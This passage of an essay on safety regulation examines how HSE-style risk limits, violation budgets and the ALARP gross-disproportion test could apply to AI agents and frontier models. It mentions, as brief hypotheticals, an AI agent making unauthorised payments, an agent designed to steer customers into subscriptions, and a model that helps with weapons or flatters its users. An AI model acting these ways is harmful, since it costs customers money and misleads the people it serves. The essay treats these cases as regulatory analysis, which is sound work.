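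All these comparisons use the risks people bear as evidence of the risks they accept. That inference is sound only if the people knew how large the risk was and had a reasonable alternative. A miner in a town with one pit may have had neither that knowledge nor another job to take. Someone who knowingly accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk on the roads, in return for getting to work, has not agreed to the same risk again from a chemical plant. HSE partly concedes this, warning that an identical risk from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone. The comparisons cannot show that anybody consented, but they are still useful for finding inconsistencies. A country that spends heavily to remove a risk of 1 in a million and ignores a similar one of 1 in 10,000 ought to have a reason for the difference.

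The risks that people bear also change. By 1999/2000, according to HSE, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas. These are industry averages, and some groups faced higher risks. Even so, if current practice showed what workers accept, the limit should have become stricter, but HSE left it at 1 in 1,000. It explained that the limits "rarely bite" and that they came from the activities that were hardest to control. Researchers do something uncomfortably similar when they give a simulated robot a higher limit because current algorithms are bad at its task. A regulator can end up fitting the limit to the worst performer even though it has no commercial reason to do so.

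Another of HSE's reasons is that people tolerate a risk in return for a benefit, such as wages or electricity, which helps to explain why a worker's limit can be higher than a neighbour's. But the benefit often goes to someone else. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people near it and serves people further away. HSE also argues that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, which is a good reason to have electricity but doesn't make up for the harm to a person who is electrocuted. The purchasing agent's customers get its benefits, while a shop that has to take back unwanted goods gets fewer or none. A regulator that applied HSE's reasoning about benefit would therefore protect the shop more strictly than the customer.

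HSE also considers how much control people have over a risk. It estimates that someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend has a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year. That is ten times the limit for workers, but nobody forbids it, because climbers choose the risk and can turn back. People living near a nuclear plant can neither choose the risk nor back out of it, which is a sound reason for a stricter limit but doesn't explain why it should be ten times stricter rather than three or a hundred. Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people living near the new station at Hinkley Point. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly achieve it, and kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general.

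HSE sometimes departs from its own numbers. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of death from gas was 1 in 1,510,000, within the broadly acceptable band. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants, often young people, by skipping simple safety checks to save money. Britain also introduced licences for adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historic risk of death was low. People care about who imposes a risk and why, as well as how large it is. They would probably mind an unauthorised payment more if the company had designed its agent to steer customers into subscriptions than if a rare software fault had caused it.

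The criterion for 50 deaths, by contrast, rests on a political decision about one place. HSE had studied the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a major accident could have harmed people living nearby. After improvements to the site, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and HSE used that judgement as its guide. In 1992 HSE put the risk at Canvey at about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, but in 2001 it gave the same frequency for 50 deaths. Casualties can include injured people, which may explain part of the difference.

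The upper limit has a better justification than any of these comparisons. Under what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much other people gain from the activity. The purchasing agent's 1,000,000 tasks might come from 20,000 customers with 50 tasks each. Suppose all 100 unauthorised payments fall on 20 customers who have an unusual type of bank account, so that each suffers five a year. The company's total is still 100, so a limit on the total would not protect those 20 people, but a limit on the risk to each person would. This argument supports having a limit but gives no basis for choosing the number.

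### Binding limits in the Netherlands

HSE uses its figures to guide its judgement. For example, when a developer wants to build houses near a hazardous plant, HSE generally advises the planning authority against it if residents' yearly risk would be above 10 in a million, raises no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between.

A Dutch decree on external safety that took effect in 2004 barred local authorities from allowing new homes, schools or hospitals where the yearly risk of death from a nearby hazardous site was above 1 in a million. The Environment and Planning Act, which replaced the decree in 2024, kept that limit. The risk is calculated for a person who stands unprotected on the same spot all year, so the result does not depend on who lives there.

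*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) compares the criteria that different countries use for nuclear plants. The Dutch figure for individual risk is again 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills n people, where n is more than 10, the Dutch criterion is a yearly frequency of 1 in 1,000, divided by n². An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore has to be a hundred times rarer. One with 100 deaths is allowed once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years.

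Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions, has two levels for each of these risks. According to Gordon and colleagues, new facilities should at least meet levels of 1 in 10,000 a year for an individual and 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 100 people. The ONR will not generally spend its resources on seeking improvements beyond 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, respectively. The Dutch criteria use these last two figures as their limits.

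A binding limit is predictable. A resident can find out whether a plan is lawful, and a company cannot talk an official into an exception. However, the outcome then depends on the calculation, and a small change in a model's assumptions can decide whether a school is legal. A company that has met the limit also has no reason to go below it unless the law separately requires it to.

Regulators of similar machines also choose very different numbers. For damage to a reactor's core, Gordon and colleagues list a Dutch limit of 1 in a million per reactor each year and an American objective of 1 in 10,000. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no numerical criteria. The Americans also justify their figure for nearby residents differently from the British. They allow a reactor to add no more than one thousandth to the risk of prompt death that people already face from other accidents,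 or about 1 in 2 million a year. The hundredfold difference between Dutch and American experts on reactor safety suggests that the limit depends a great deal on how cautious a country wants to be.

### Turning a limit on risk into a violation budget

None of these limits mentions violations, but a regulator can convert them. Suppose a person deals with an agent n times a year, the agent commits a violation in a fraction v of its tasks, and a fraction f of violations are fatal. When these risks are small, the person's yearly risk of death is approximately n × v × f. If the regulator sets a limit L on that risk, the highest violation rate it can allow is:

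v = L / (n × f)

Take an agent that manages repeat prescriptions. Each patient deals with it 50 times a year, and one violation in 10,000 is fatal. If 10 million people use the agent, it handles 500 million tasks a year, and HSE's two boundaries for the public give these budgets:

| Yearly limit per person | Violations allowed | Violations a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 per 10,000 tasks | 100,000 | 10 |
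| 1 in 10,000 | 2 per 100 tasks | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The budgets are surprisingly large. Most people would consider an agent useless if it got 2 prescriptions in 100 wrong, yet it would be within the risk limit of 1 in 10,000. The budgets are this large because f, the share of violations that are fatal, is small, and f is the hardest of the quantities to know. If one violation in 1,000 were fatal, both budgets would shrink by a factor of ten. The budgets also depend on n, the number of tasks per patient per year, and a chronically ill patient might use the agent 500 times a year. To keep that patient's risk below 1 in a million, the agent could make only 2 violations per 100,000 tasks, so the regulator has to set the budget for the heaviest users, not the average one.

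The last column shows why a limit on individual risk is not enough. An annual risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for each patient, but among 10 million patients it means about 10 deaths a year. If the company signed up 100 million patients, about 100 would die each year, and the agent would still be within its limit. Each patient's risk would be the same as before, but a health minister would reasonably want to know the total.

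An average of 10 deaths a year can also arise in different ways. Ten patients might die in unrelated incidents every year, or the agent might be nearly harmless until a faulty update, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each year, kills 10,000 patients in a week. Each patient's yearly risk is 1 in a million in both cases. Only the second would exceed HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more, because 1 in 1,000 is five times the limit of 1 in 5,000. Under the Dutch formula, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be 1 in 100 billion a year, which no company could show from experience that it had met. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit something as different as a burst dam, so a regulator would need to work out a new figure for software. Software needs such a limit because thousands of copies of an agent can share a fault in a way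 that thousands of human pharmacists do not.

Risks also add up across agents. If a person uses 20 agents and each adds a risk of 1 in a million, the total is 20 in a million. HSE faced this problem with nuclear reactors. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had decided that it could not say how many reactors would be too many, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and companies would propose stations one at a time. It settled for limiting the risk of a major accident at each plant, which is easier to apply but lets the total risk grow with every approval.

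The same method works for harms other than death, although HSE provides no figures for them. A regulator might decide that a customer with 50 tasks a year should have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unauthorised payment that year, instead of the present 1 in 200. The purchasing agent could then make at most one unauthorised payment per 50,000 tasks, or 20 a year instead of 100. To cover shared faults, the regulator could also limit the chance that a single error causes more than, say, 10,000 unauthorised payments.

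### Proposals for advanced AI

Several groups have proposed something similar for the most capable AI systems. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They find that government agencies in those four industries commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. AI companies define the acceptable risk themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice.

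Their comparison gives more support to having an agency decide than to having it set a number. American aviation rules do set a number, requiring critical system failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. But drug regulators weigh each drug's benefits against its risks, and Behrens and Özcan note that numerical thresholds play a smaller part in British nuclear regulation. Several of these regimes also began only after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after a series of dams had failed, including the Teton dam in 1976.

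*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the most detailed argument for numerical limits. It uses "risk threshold" to mean a direct limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Someone would then model how the system could lead to that damage, find the level of ability at which the risk would cross the threshold, and require stronger safeguards from that level upwards. The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks would then be based on a stated amount of harm.

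Koessler and colleagues think that setting the threshold in advance would make it harder for a company with a product ready to persuade itself that the risk it has found is acceptable. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the figure. But they also think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle decisions alone, and that a threshold would tempt companies to produce low estimates. For now, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. A regulator that followed this advice would publish a number but let other considerations override it, much as HSE does.

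Experts on AI policy seem to like HSE's structure more than its reasoning. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
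| There should be a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Thresholds should draw on those in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Thresholds should reflect the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

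The experts mildly favoured borrowing from industries that use figures like HSE's, but they were neutral about inferring acceptance from everyday behaviour, on which HSE's figures depend heavily. They also preferred a panel to a government acting alone, a preference that a regulator could partly address by consulting a panel before it sets the number. The survey is limited evidence because most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

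In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on an expert meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards agreed in advance for each tier. In one illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm is acceptable but a 5 per cent chance is not. They would use numbers wherever the evidence allows and written scenarios elsewhere. Cyberattacks look like a promising place to start, because organisations already report them and small harms will probably appear before large ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate.

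Caputo and colleagues say that who sets the levels is an important political question, which governments are currently leaving to the companies. They also point out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI developers, and that regulators cannot add up the risks if each company measures them differently. A regulator can therefore require every company to count the same things even before it chooses a limit.

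The lack of reliable estimates is a weaker objection to limits on everyday violations such as unauthorised payments, although proving that an agent meets a given rate is a separate problem.

### Automated driving

Automated driving is the nearest precedent, because governments have already had to consider how often an AI system may kill someone. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in August 2022, sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and of how competent and careful people drive. It also gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accidents involving cars, lorries, buses and coaches in the EU. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with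 similar transport.

At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles running ten hours a day would cause between three and four deaths a year. Someone who rode alone for an hour a day would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of being killed each year, even if everyone killed were a passenger. That is within HSE's tolerable band for the public, and somewhat lower than the 1 in 16,800 that HSE gave for all road accidents in 1999.

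Britain has chosen a standard with no number in it. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary has to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This should be stricter than matching the accident statistics, because drunk, tired and distracted drivers cause many of the accidents. British law already uses a similar test for careless driving, which it defines as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. But nobody separately records the deaths that careful drivers cause, so someone has to estimate how many crashes a careful driver would have avoided before the standard can be expressed as a rate.

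A regulator could hold purchasing agents to the standard of a careful and competent clerk. If such a clerk made one unauthorised payment in 20,000 orders, an agent that made one in 10,000 would fail. This benchmark avoids part of the difficulty with HSE's comparisons, because nobody has to accept a new risk if the agent makes the same kind of mistakes as the clerk it replaces, no more often, and they affect the same people.

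The argument does not work when the agent adds to what people were doing before. Cheap automated taxis may put more vehicles on the road, and a purchasing agent may place thousands of small orders that no company would have paid a clerk to handle. The 2024 Act deals with this through a further aim that Britain's roads be safer with automated vehicles than they would have been without them. For purchasing agents, the equivalent would be a limit on all unauthorised payments, whether made by people or software. To set it, a regulator would first have to find out how many unauthorised payments human staff make now.

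## The case for a duty to keep reducing violations until the cost is grossly disproportionate

Once the purchasing agent meets a regulator's limit of 20 unauthorised payments a year, the company has no reason to aim for ten, even if that would be cheap. An ALARP duty ("as low as reasonably practicable") would give it a reason. In British safety law, a company may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and it may not refuse on that ground if the risk is in HSE's unacceptable band.

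Under an ALARP duty for AI agents, nobody would set an allowed number of violations in advance. If an agent still made 20 unauthorised payments a year, the company would have to show that every remaining way to prevent some of them would cost far too much for the harm it would prevent. When a safeguard became cheaper, the company would have to reconsider it without waiting for a regulator to publish a stricter limit.

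The duty leaves the calculation with the company, which knows most about its agent, but makes it count harm to everyone. The company would therefore have to cut its unauthorised payments from 100 to 50, which it had no reason to do while it paid for only part of the harm. A customer who loses £500 also gets a better answer, because the company has to explain what it would have taken to prevent her loss and why that was too much to ask, and can't tell her that she fell within its allowance.

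### The death of Joseph Edwards

The test comes from a mining accident that killed Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales. He was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell on him. The side was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. Hidden in it was a fossilised tree, which formed what miners call a glassy slant, a slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it.

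The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, argued that the side had been strong and firm, with nothing to reveal the flaw. It also argued that having to support this roadway would mean having to support every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

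In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". He said the mine owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has done its duty if it can show that the two are grossly disproportionate and the risk is insignificant in relation to the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this assessment before the accident.

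The Board lost because it had never weighed the risk against the cost of preventing it. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by a British legal advice organisation, the Board's officials had not considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The cost of supporting every roadway was also the wrong figure to use, because the Board had to support only those that needed it. The Board, not the dead man's side, had the burden of proof, so its failure to investigate counted against it.

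An AI company would be in the Board's position if it had never asked how many of its agent's mistakes it could prevent. It could not defend itself by working out what safeguards would cost only after a customer complained. It also could not argue that human review of all 1,000,000 tasks would be ruinously expensive if most of the unauthorised payments came from free trials and it could have reviewed only the tasks involving them.

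### How HSE applies the test

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its staff, the duty-holder (the person or company responsible for controlling the risk) must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure can therefore be required even if it costs somewhat more than its benefits are worth. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

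Most employers never have to calculate whether a precaution's cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE expects them to begin with relevant good practice, meaning standards it has recognised as satisfying the law when an employer applies them appropriately to a relevant case. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says these can come from approved codes of practice, official guidance, technical standards or an industry's own guidance. An approved code has a special legal status, so if HSE prosecutes an employer that ignored one, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer can show that it complied with the law some other way.

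Good practice is a minimum, so an employer that prefers a different method must show that the risks are no greater. Where many people could die at once, it may have to do more than good practice requires. HSE favours practices that eliminate a hazard or control it physically over ones that rely on people following procedures. For the purchasing agent, a payment card that declines anything over £100 would resemble a physical control, since it works however badly the agent behaves, while an instruction not to overspend is closer to a procedure.

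Cost-benefit analysis helps when good practice is missing, out of date or hard to apply. HSE will not accept it as the only argument for a decision, or as a way to undermine existing standards. The employer must multiply the benefit of a measure by a disproportion factor, and may refuse the measure only if its cost exceeds the result. The factor rises with the risk, so an employer whose workers are in serious danger has to pay more for the same improvement.

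HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and it notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Its inspectors use rules of thumb. Nuclear site inspectors start from figures HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry. Inspectors of chemical plants and other major hazards use the figures in HSE's guidance, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*.

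| Inspectors | Risk | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Workers | Up to 3 |
| Nuclear | Public, low risk | 2 |
| Nuclear | Public, high risk | 10 |
| Major hazards | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly at least 2 |
| Major hazards | At the boundary of unacceptable | At least 10 |

Industry has partly filled the gap. The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) recommends a factor of 10 in its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), except for members that have already established their own. According to slides from a UKOPA meeting (2006), the factor is rarely more than about 30.

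A factor above 1 needs some defence, because it makes companies spend more on preventing harm than they think preventing it is worth. UKOPA puts the value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million or more. At a factor of 10, a pipeline operator might have to spend £25 million to prevent one death, while a health service that could prevent a death for £2.5 million would prevent ten with the same money. But if the operator didn't have to spend the £25 million, its shareholders would probably keep it rather than give it to the health service, which weakens this objection. The operator also makes the estimates, gains from low ones, and imposes the remaining risk on people who may get nothing in return. Those are good reasons for a factor above 1, but an inspector can't use them to decide whether it should be 2 or 10.

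### HSE's chemical plant

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views on what a company may count, includes a worked example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years, which makes the chance of an explosion during its lifetime about 1 in 4,000. The checklist values the harm like this:

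| Harm | Number | Value of preventing each | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The explosion would do £32.8 million of harm, but it is so unlikely that eliminating the risk is worth only £8,200. The checklist suggests that a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £82,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

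£82,000 is not much for a company to spend on preventing 20 deaths, and the figure is very sensitive to the estimated frequency. HSE warns that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If explosions were ten times as likely, the company might have to spend £820,000. The UKOPA checklist addresses this with cautious inputs and a check on how much the answer changes when the inputs do. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the company could not convincingly refuse a £100,000 safeguard just because it costs more than £82,000. It would have a convincing case only if the cost were above about £246,000, or if it had already used the most pessimistic inputs.

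### A second check on the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing company could add a second AI system that reviews every payment before it goes through. The system would cost £90,000 a year and prevent 80 of the 100 unauthorised payments. At an average harm of £500 each, the benefit would be £40,000, so the cost would be 2.25 times the benefit.

At a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to install the check, because it could refuse only if the cost were above £120,000. At a factor of 2 it could refuse, because the limit would be £80,000. Whoever sets the factor therefore decides whether the agent makes 100 unauthorised payments a year or 20. HSE's rules of thumb don't help here, since they depend on a person's risk of death. Nobody has said whether a 1 in 200 chance of losing £500 is high or low, and the company would naturally call it low.

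The result at a factor of 2 is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the average harm were £563 instead of £500, the company would have to install the check at either factor. The same would be true if the price of the check fell to £75,000, so the duty can tighten without a new decision by a regulator.

How the company accounts for refunds can also change the answer. It refunds two-fifths of the money its agent misspends, so the check would save it £16,000 in refunds. The UKOPA checklist says that a company should subtract such savings from the cost. The cost is then £74,000 and the benefit to other people £24,000, a ratio of 3.1, so the company could refuse the check even at a factor of 3. If it instead counts the avoided refunds as a benefit, the ratio returns to 2.25. The checklist notes that some companies count the avoided cost of rebuilding a damaged plant as a benefit,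 and that this favours safety because the factor then multiplies a larger benefit.

Companies may also count lost output if a measure permanently slows a plant down, which is much like the usefulness an agent loses when engineers restrict it. But they may not count costs that fall on the public. That exclusion suits chemical plants better than agents, whose safeguards often take up customers' time. Suppose the company replaces the second check with a request for customers to approve every purchase, which takes them 30 seconds. The request also prevents 80 unauthorised payments, and it costs the company almost nothing. But customers spend more than 8,300 hours a year on it, worth £125,000 at £15 an hour, or over three times the harm it prevents. Under the test, the request would still count as well worth its cost unless it drove enough customers away.

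The order of decisions also matters. Suppose the company first asks customers to confirm only recurring charges, which costs £15,000 and prevents 60 unauthorised payments. A year later it considers the second AI system, which would stop four-fifths of the remaining 40. That system would cost £90,000 and prevent only £16,000 of harm, a ratio of 5.6, so the company can refuse it if the factor is 3. Had the company assessed both safeguards together, they would have cost £105,000 and prevented £46,000 of harm. The ratio would have been 2.3, and the company would have had to adopt both. HSE tells its inspectors to judge options and combinations of options against the same starting point, which makes it harder for a company to gain by splitting the decision, but an inspector would have to notice the split.

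### Challenges in court

The European Commission tried to have the British test declared unlawful in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05). A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure their workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and lets countries excuse them only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British employers a further excuse based on cost. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. The court did not say that gross disproportion was the right threshold.

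ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research institute that criticised Britain's arguments in the case, gave an example of how the phrase can leave workers unprotected. An employer had chosen and placed towers on a work site in a way that created a serious danger of electrocution. The workers did not follow their instructions, and a court held that the employer had done everything reasonably practicable because it could not foresee how they would act. The court did not ask why they had not followed the instructions. An AI company could use the same defence if its customers clicked through warnings without reading them, even if it had designed the warnings badly.

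The more serious challenge came from the UK Supreme Court. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned a woman who lost some of her hearing after working in a knitting factory from 1971 to 1989, where the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels. By three votes to two, the court held that her employer was not liable. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, also rejected the idea that an employer must show gross disproportion. He called this test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which required the employer to show only that it had done what was reasonably practicable.

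If other courts followed this remark, the disproportion factor might fall towards 1 and the purchasing company could refuse its second check. The company would still have to prove its case, so *Edwards* would keep much of its force. Critics have another reason to doubt that *Edwards* governs modern safety law. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a magazine article for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. But *Baker* was also a civil claim under an older statute, the Factories Act 1961, so the same objection weakens Lord Mance's remark as a guide to the 1974 Act.

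HSE has continued to use the test. According to UKOPA, the Irish energy regulator's guidance treats the duty as higher than the ordinary duty of care in negligence, which is close to the opposite of what Lord Mance said. HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework. Parliament could settle the argument by replacing the test. Until it does, a company that reads the law as Lord Mance did and an inspector who reads it as HSE does could disagree about any measure that costs more than it saves.

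### From welds to frontier models

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, which has co-authors at HSE, shows how easily the word "gross" can drop out when researchers apply the test to AI. Its example is a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. One option is for an inspector to examine every image, at £350 each. Another is to use the network and send an image to an inspector only if the network reports one of the two more dangerous defects, cracking or lack of penetration (a weld that does not go deep enough). These are the expected costs per image, including inspections, repairs and failures:

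| True state of the weld | Inspector checks every image | Network with selective checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,825 |

The network saves money on sound welds and loses it on defective ones, because a missed defect can lead to a leak or a rupture. If the three defects are equally common, the network is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5 per cent of welds are sound.

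For 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound, having an inspector check every image costs about £276,000 more on the sound welds and saves about £167,000 on the defective ones. The paper's method favours the network because using it lowers the total cost. But if the savings came entirely from avoiding harm to people, keeping the inspector would cost only 1.65 times the benefit, and a disproportion factor of 2 would require the company to do so. HSE might not reach that calculation, since it does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides. The paper assumes that inspectors never make mistakes, so the network might do better if their error rates were realistic.

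The paper also uses the same reasoning to decide when a company may stop testing. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, it calculates that further testing of the network is worth at most £5,107, and it treats the risk as ALARP once testing would cost more than it is worth. That rule is sensible for a company spending its own money. Under *Edwards*, a company that endangers other people would have to keep testing until the cost was grossly disproportionate. At a factor of 3, that would mean spending up to about £15,300.

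In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply ALARP to the most capable AI models. They write about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In their view, AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the engines passed their tests. An ALARP duty fits this criticism well because it would require a developer to ask what more it could do while choosing its training data, when many of the cheapest safeguards are still available.

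Their example concerns a model that might help someone make a weapon. The training data include dangerous information, which the developer cannot remove completely. It therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds a further method, deliberative alignment, to reduce the harmful answers that still get through. The developer, as "risk owner", then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more. The example doesn't put a cost on any of these steps or name a measure that the developer considered and rejected. A court applying *Edwards* would want to know about rejected measures, because a list of precautions taken, such as the roadways the National Coal Board did support, doesn't show that the cost of doing more was grossly disproportionate.

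Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, but also that the risk owner is responsible for accepting it. Both can be true if the law sets the test and the developer applies it first. Without a regulator to check the result, however, the developer would be choosing its own disproportion factor and would have as much freedom under an ALARP duty as under a limit it had written for itself.

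### When good practice is young

ALARP usually works because others have already worked out what good practice requires. In the nuclear industry, companies mostly meet the duty by applying established good practice and standards, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. AI developers have little established practice and few standards to apply. Feakins and colleagues regard this as one of the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI, because engineers in other fields derive many of their safety requirements from regulations and industry standards.

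Under HSE's procedure for new technologies, a company follows whatever good practice exists, asks what more it could do, and then compares the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* lists unusual work without established good practice among the situations its detailed ALARP guidance is for. Britain already applies the ALARP test to spaceflight, a young industry. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a company that wants a launch licence must show in a safety case that its risks are ALARP. This is manageable when a regulator can read each application closely before a launch, but it would be much harder for thousands of businesses that each connect an agent to their own payment systems.

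The speed of change makes this worse. *Baker* shows how long good practice can stay out of date. Employers could rely on a 1972 government code that recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels until the late 1980s, when European proposals and a British consultation pointed to a lower limit. Lord Mance accepted that employers must keep up with new knowledge, but approved an earlier judge's warning that courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". If developers replace the model behind an agent every few months, a code that took even two years to agree could describe safeguards for a system nobody uses any more.

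HSE tells its staff not to enforce a stricter practice that a few employers have adopted until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good. This protects small companies from having to copy the richest one, but in a new industry it also means that good practice requires little if every company does little. HSE mentions consulting groups including employers, trade associations, trade unions, safety professionals and suppliers. An equivalent process for purchasing agents would need to add customers and shops, or the people who lose money would have no part in writing the standard.

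HSE accepts that bringing an old plant up to the standard of a new one may not be reasonably practicable, because rebuilding is expensive. An AI developer would rarely have that excuse, because it can often send the same improvement to every copy of an agent at once. Good practice for agents could also include methods that remain useful when the model changes, such as measuring violations again after each update, limiting how much an agent can spend without a person's approval, and keeping the previous version ready in case the new one does worse.

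### When any cost seems proportionate

The possibility of an existential catastrophe complicates the calculation. Feakins and colleagues note that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing one, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer could still release the model when reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to adopt every safeguard that reduced the probability at all, including never releasing the model.

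A finite value avoids that result but makes the answer depend on a guess. At UKOPA's £2.5 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of £20 quadrillion. A safeguard that reduced the probability by 1 in a million would be worth £20 billion, and at a factor of 10 the developer might have to spend £200 billion on it. If the reduction were 1 in a billion, the limit would be £200 million. Nobody can measure such small changes in the probability of an event that has never happened, so a developer and a regulator could each choose an estimate that gave the answer they wanted.

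The developer's costs are also open to dispute. The UKOPA checklist distinguishes lost production from deferred production. If an oil company stops work to install a safety measure, the oil is still in the ground afterwards, so the company can count the interest on the delayed income as a cost, but not the income itself. A developer that delayed a model for six months would say that its income was lost, because competitors would have released better models by then. It might be right, but this argument would be strongest for the companies facing the most competition.

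HSE has a more practical way of handling rare disasters that relies less on multiplication. Under its guidance on major hazards, inspectors take a precautionary approach if two conditions hold. First, evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect must give good reason to think that serious harm could occur, even if it is unlikely. Second, the science must be too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out with confidence. The company should then adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. The first condition excludes disasters that somebody has merely imagined. The approach also lets an inspector ask for tighter security or a slower release without first agreeing on whether the probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

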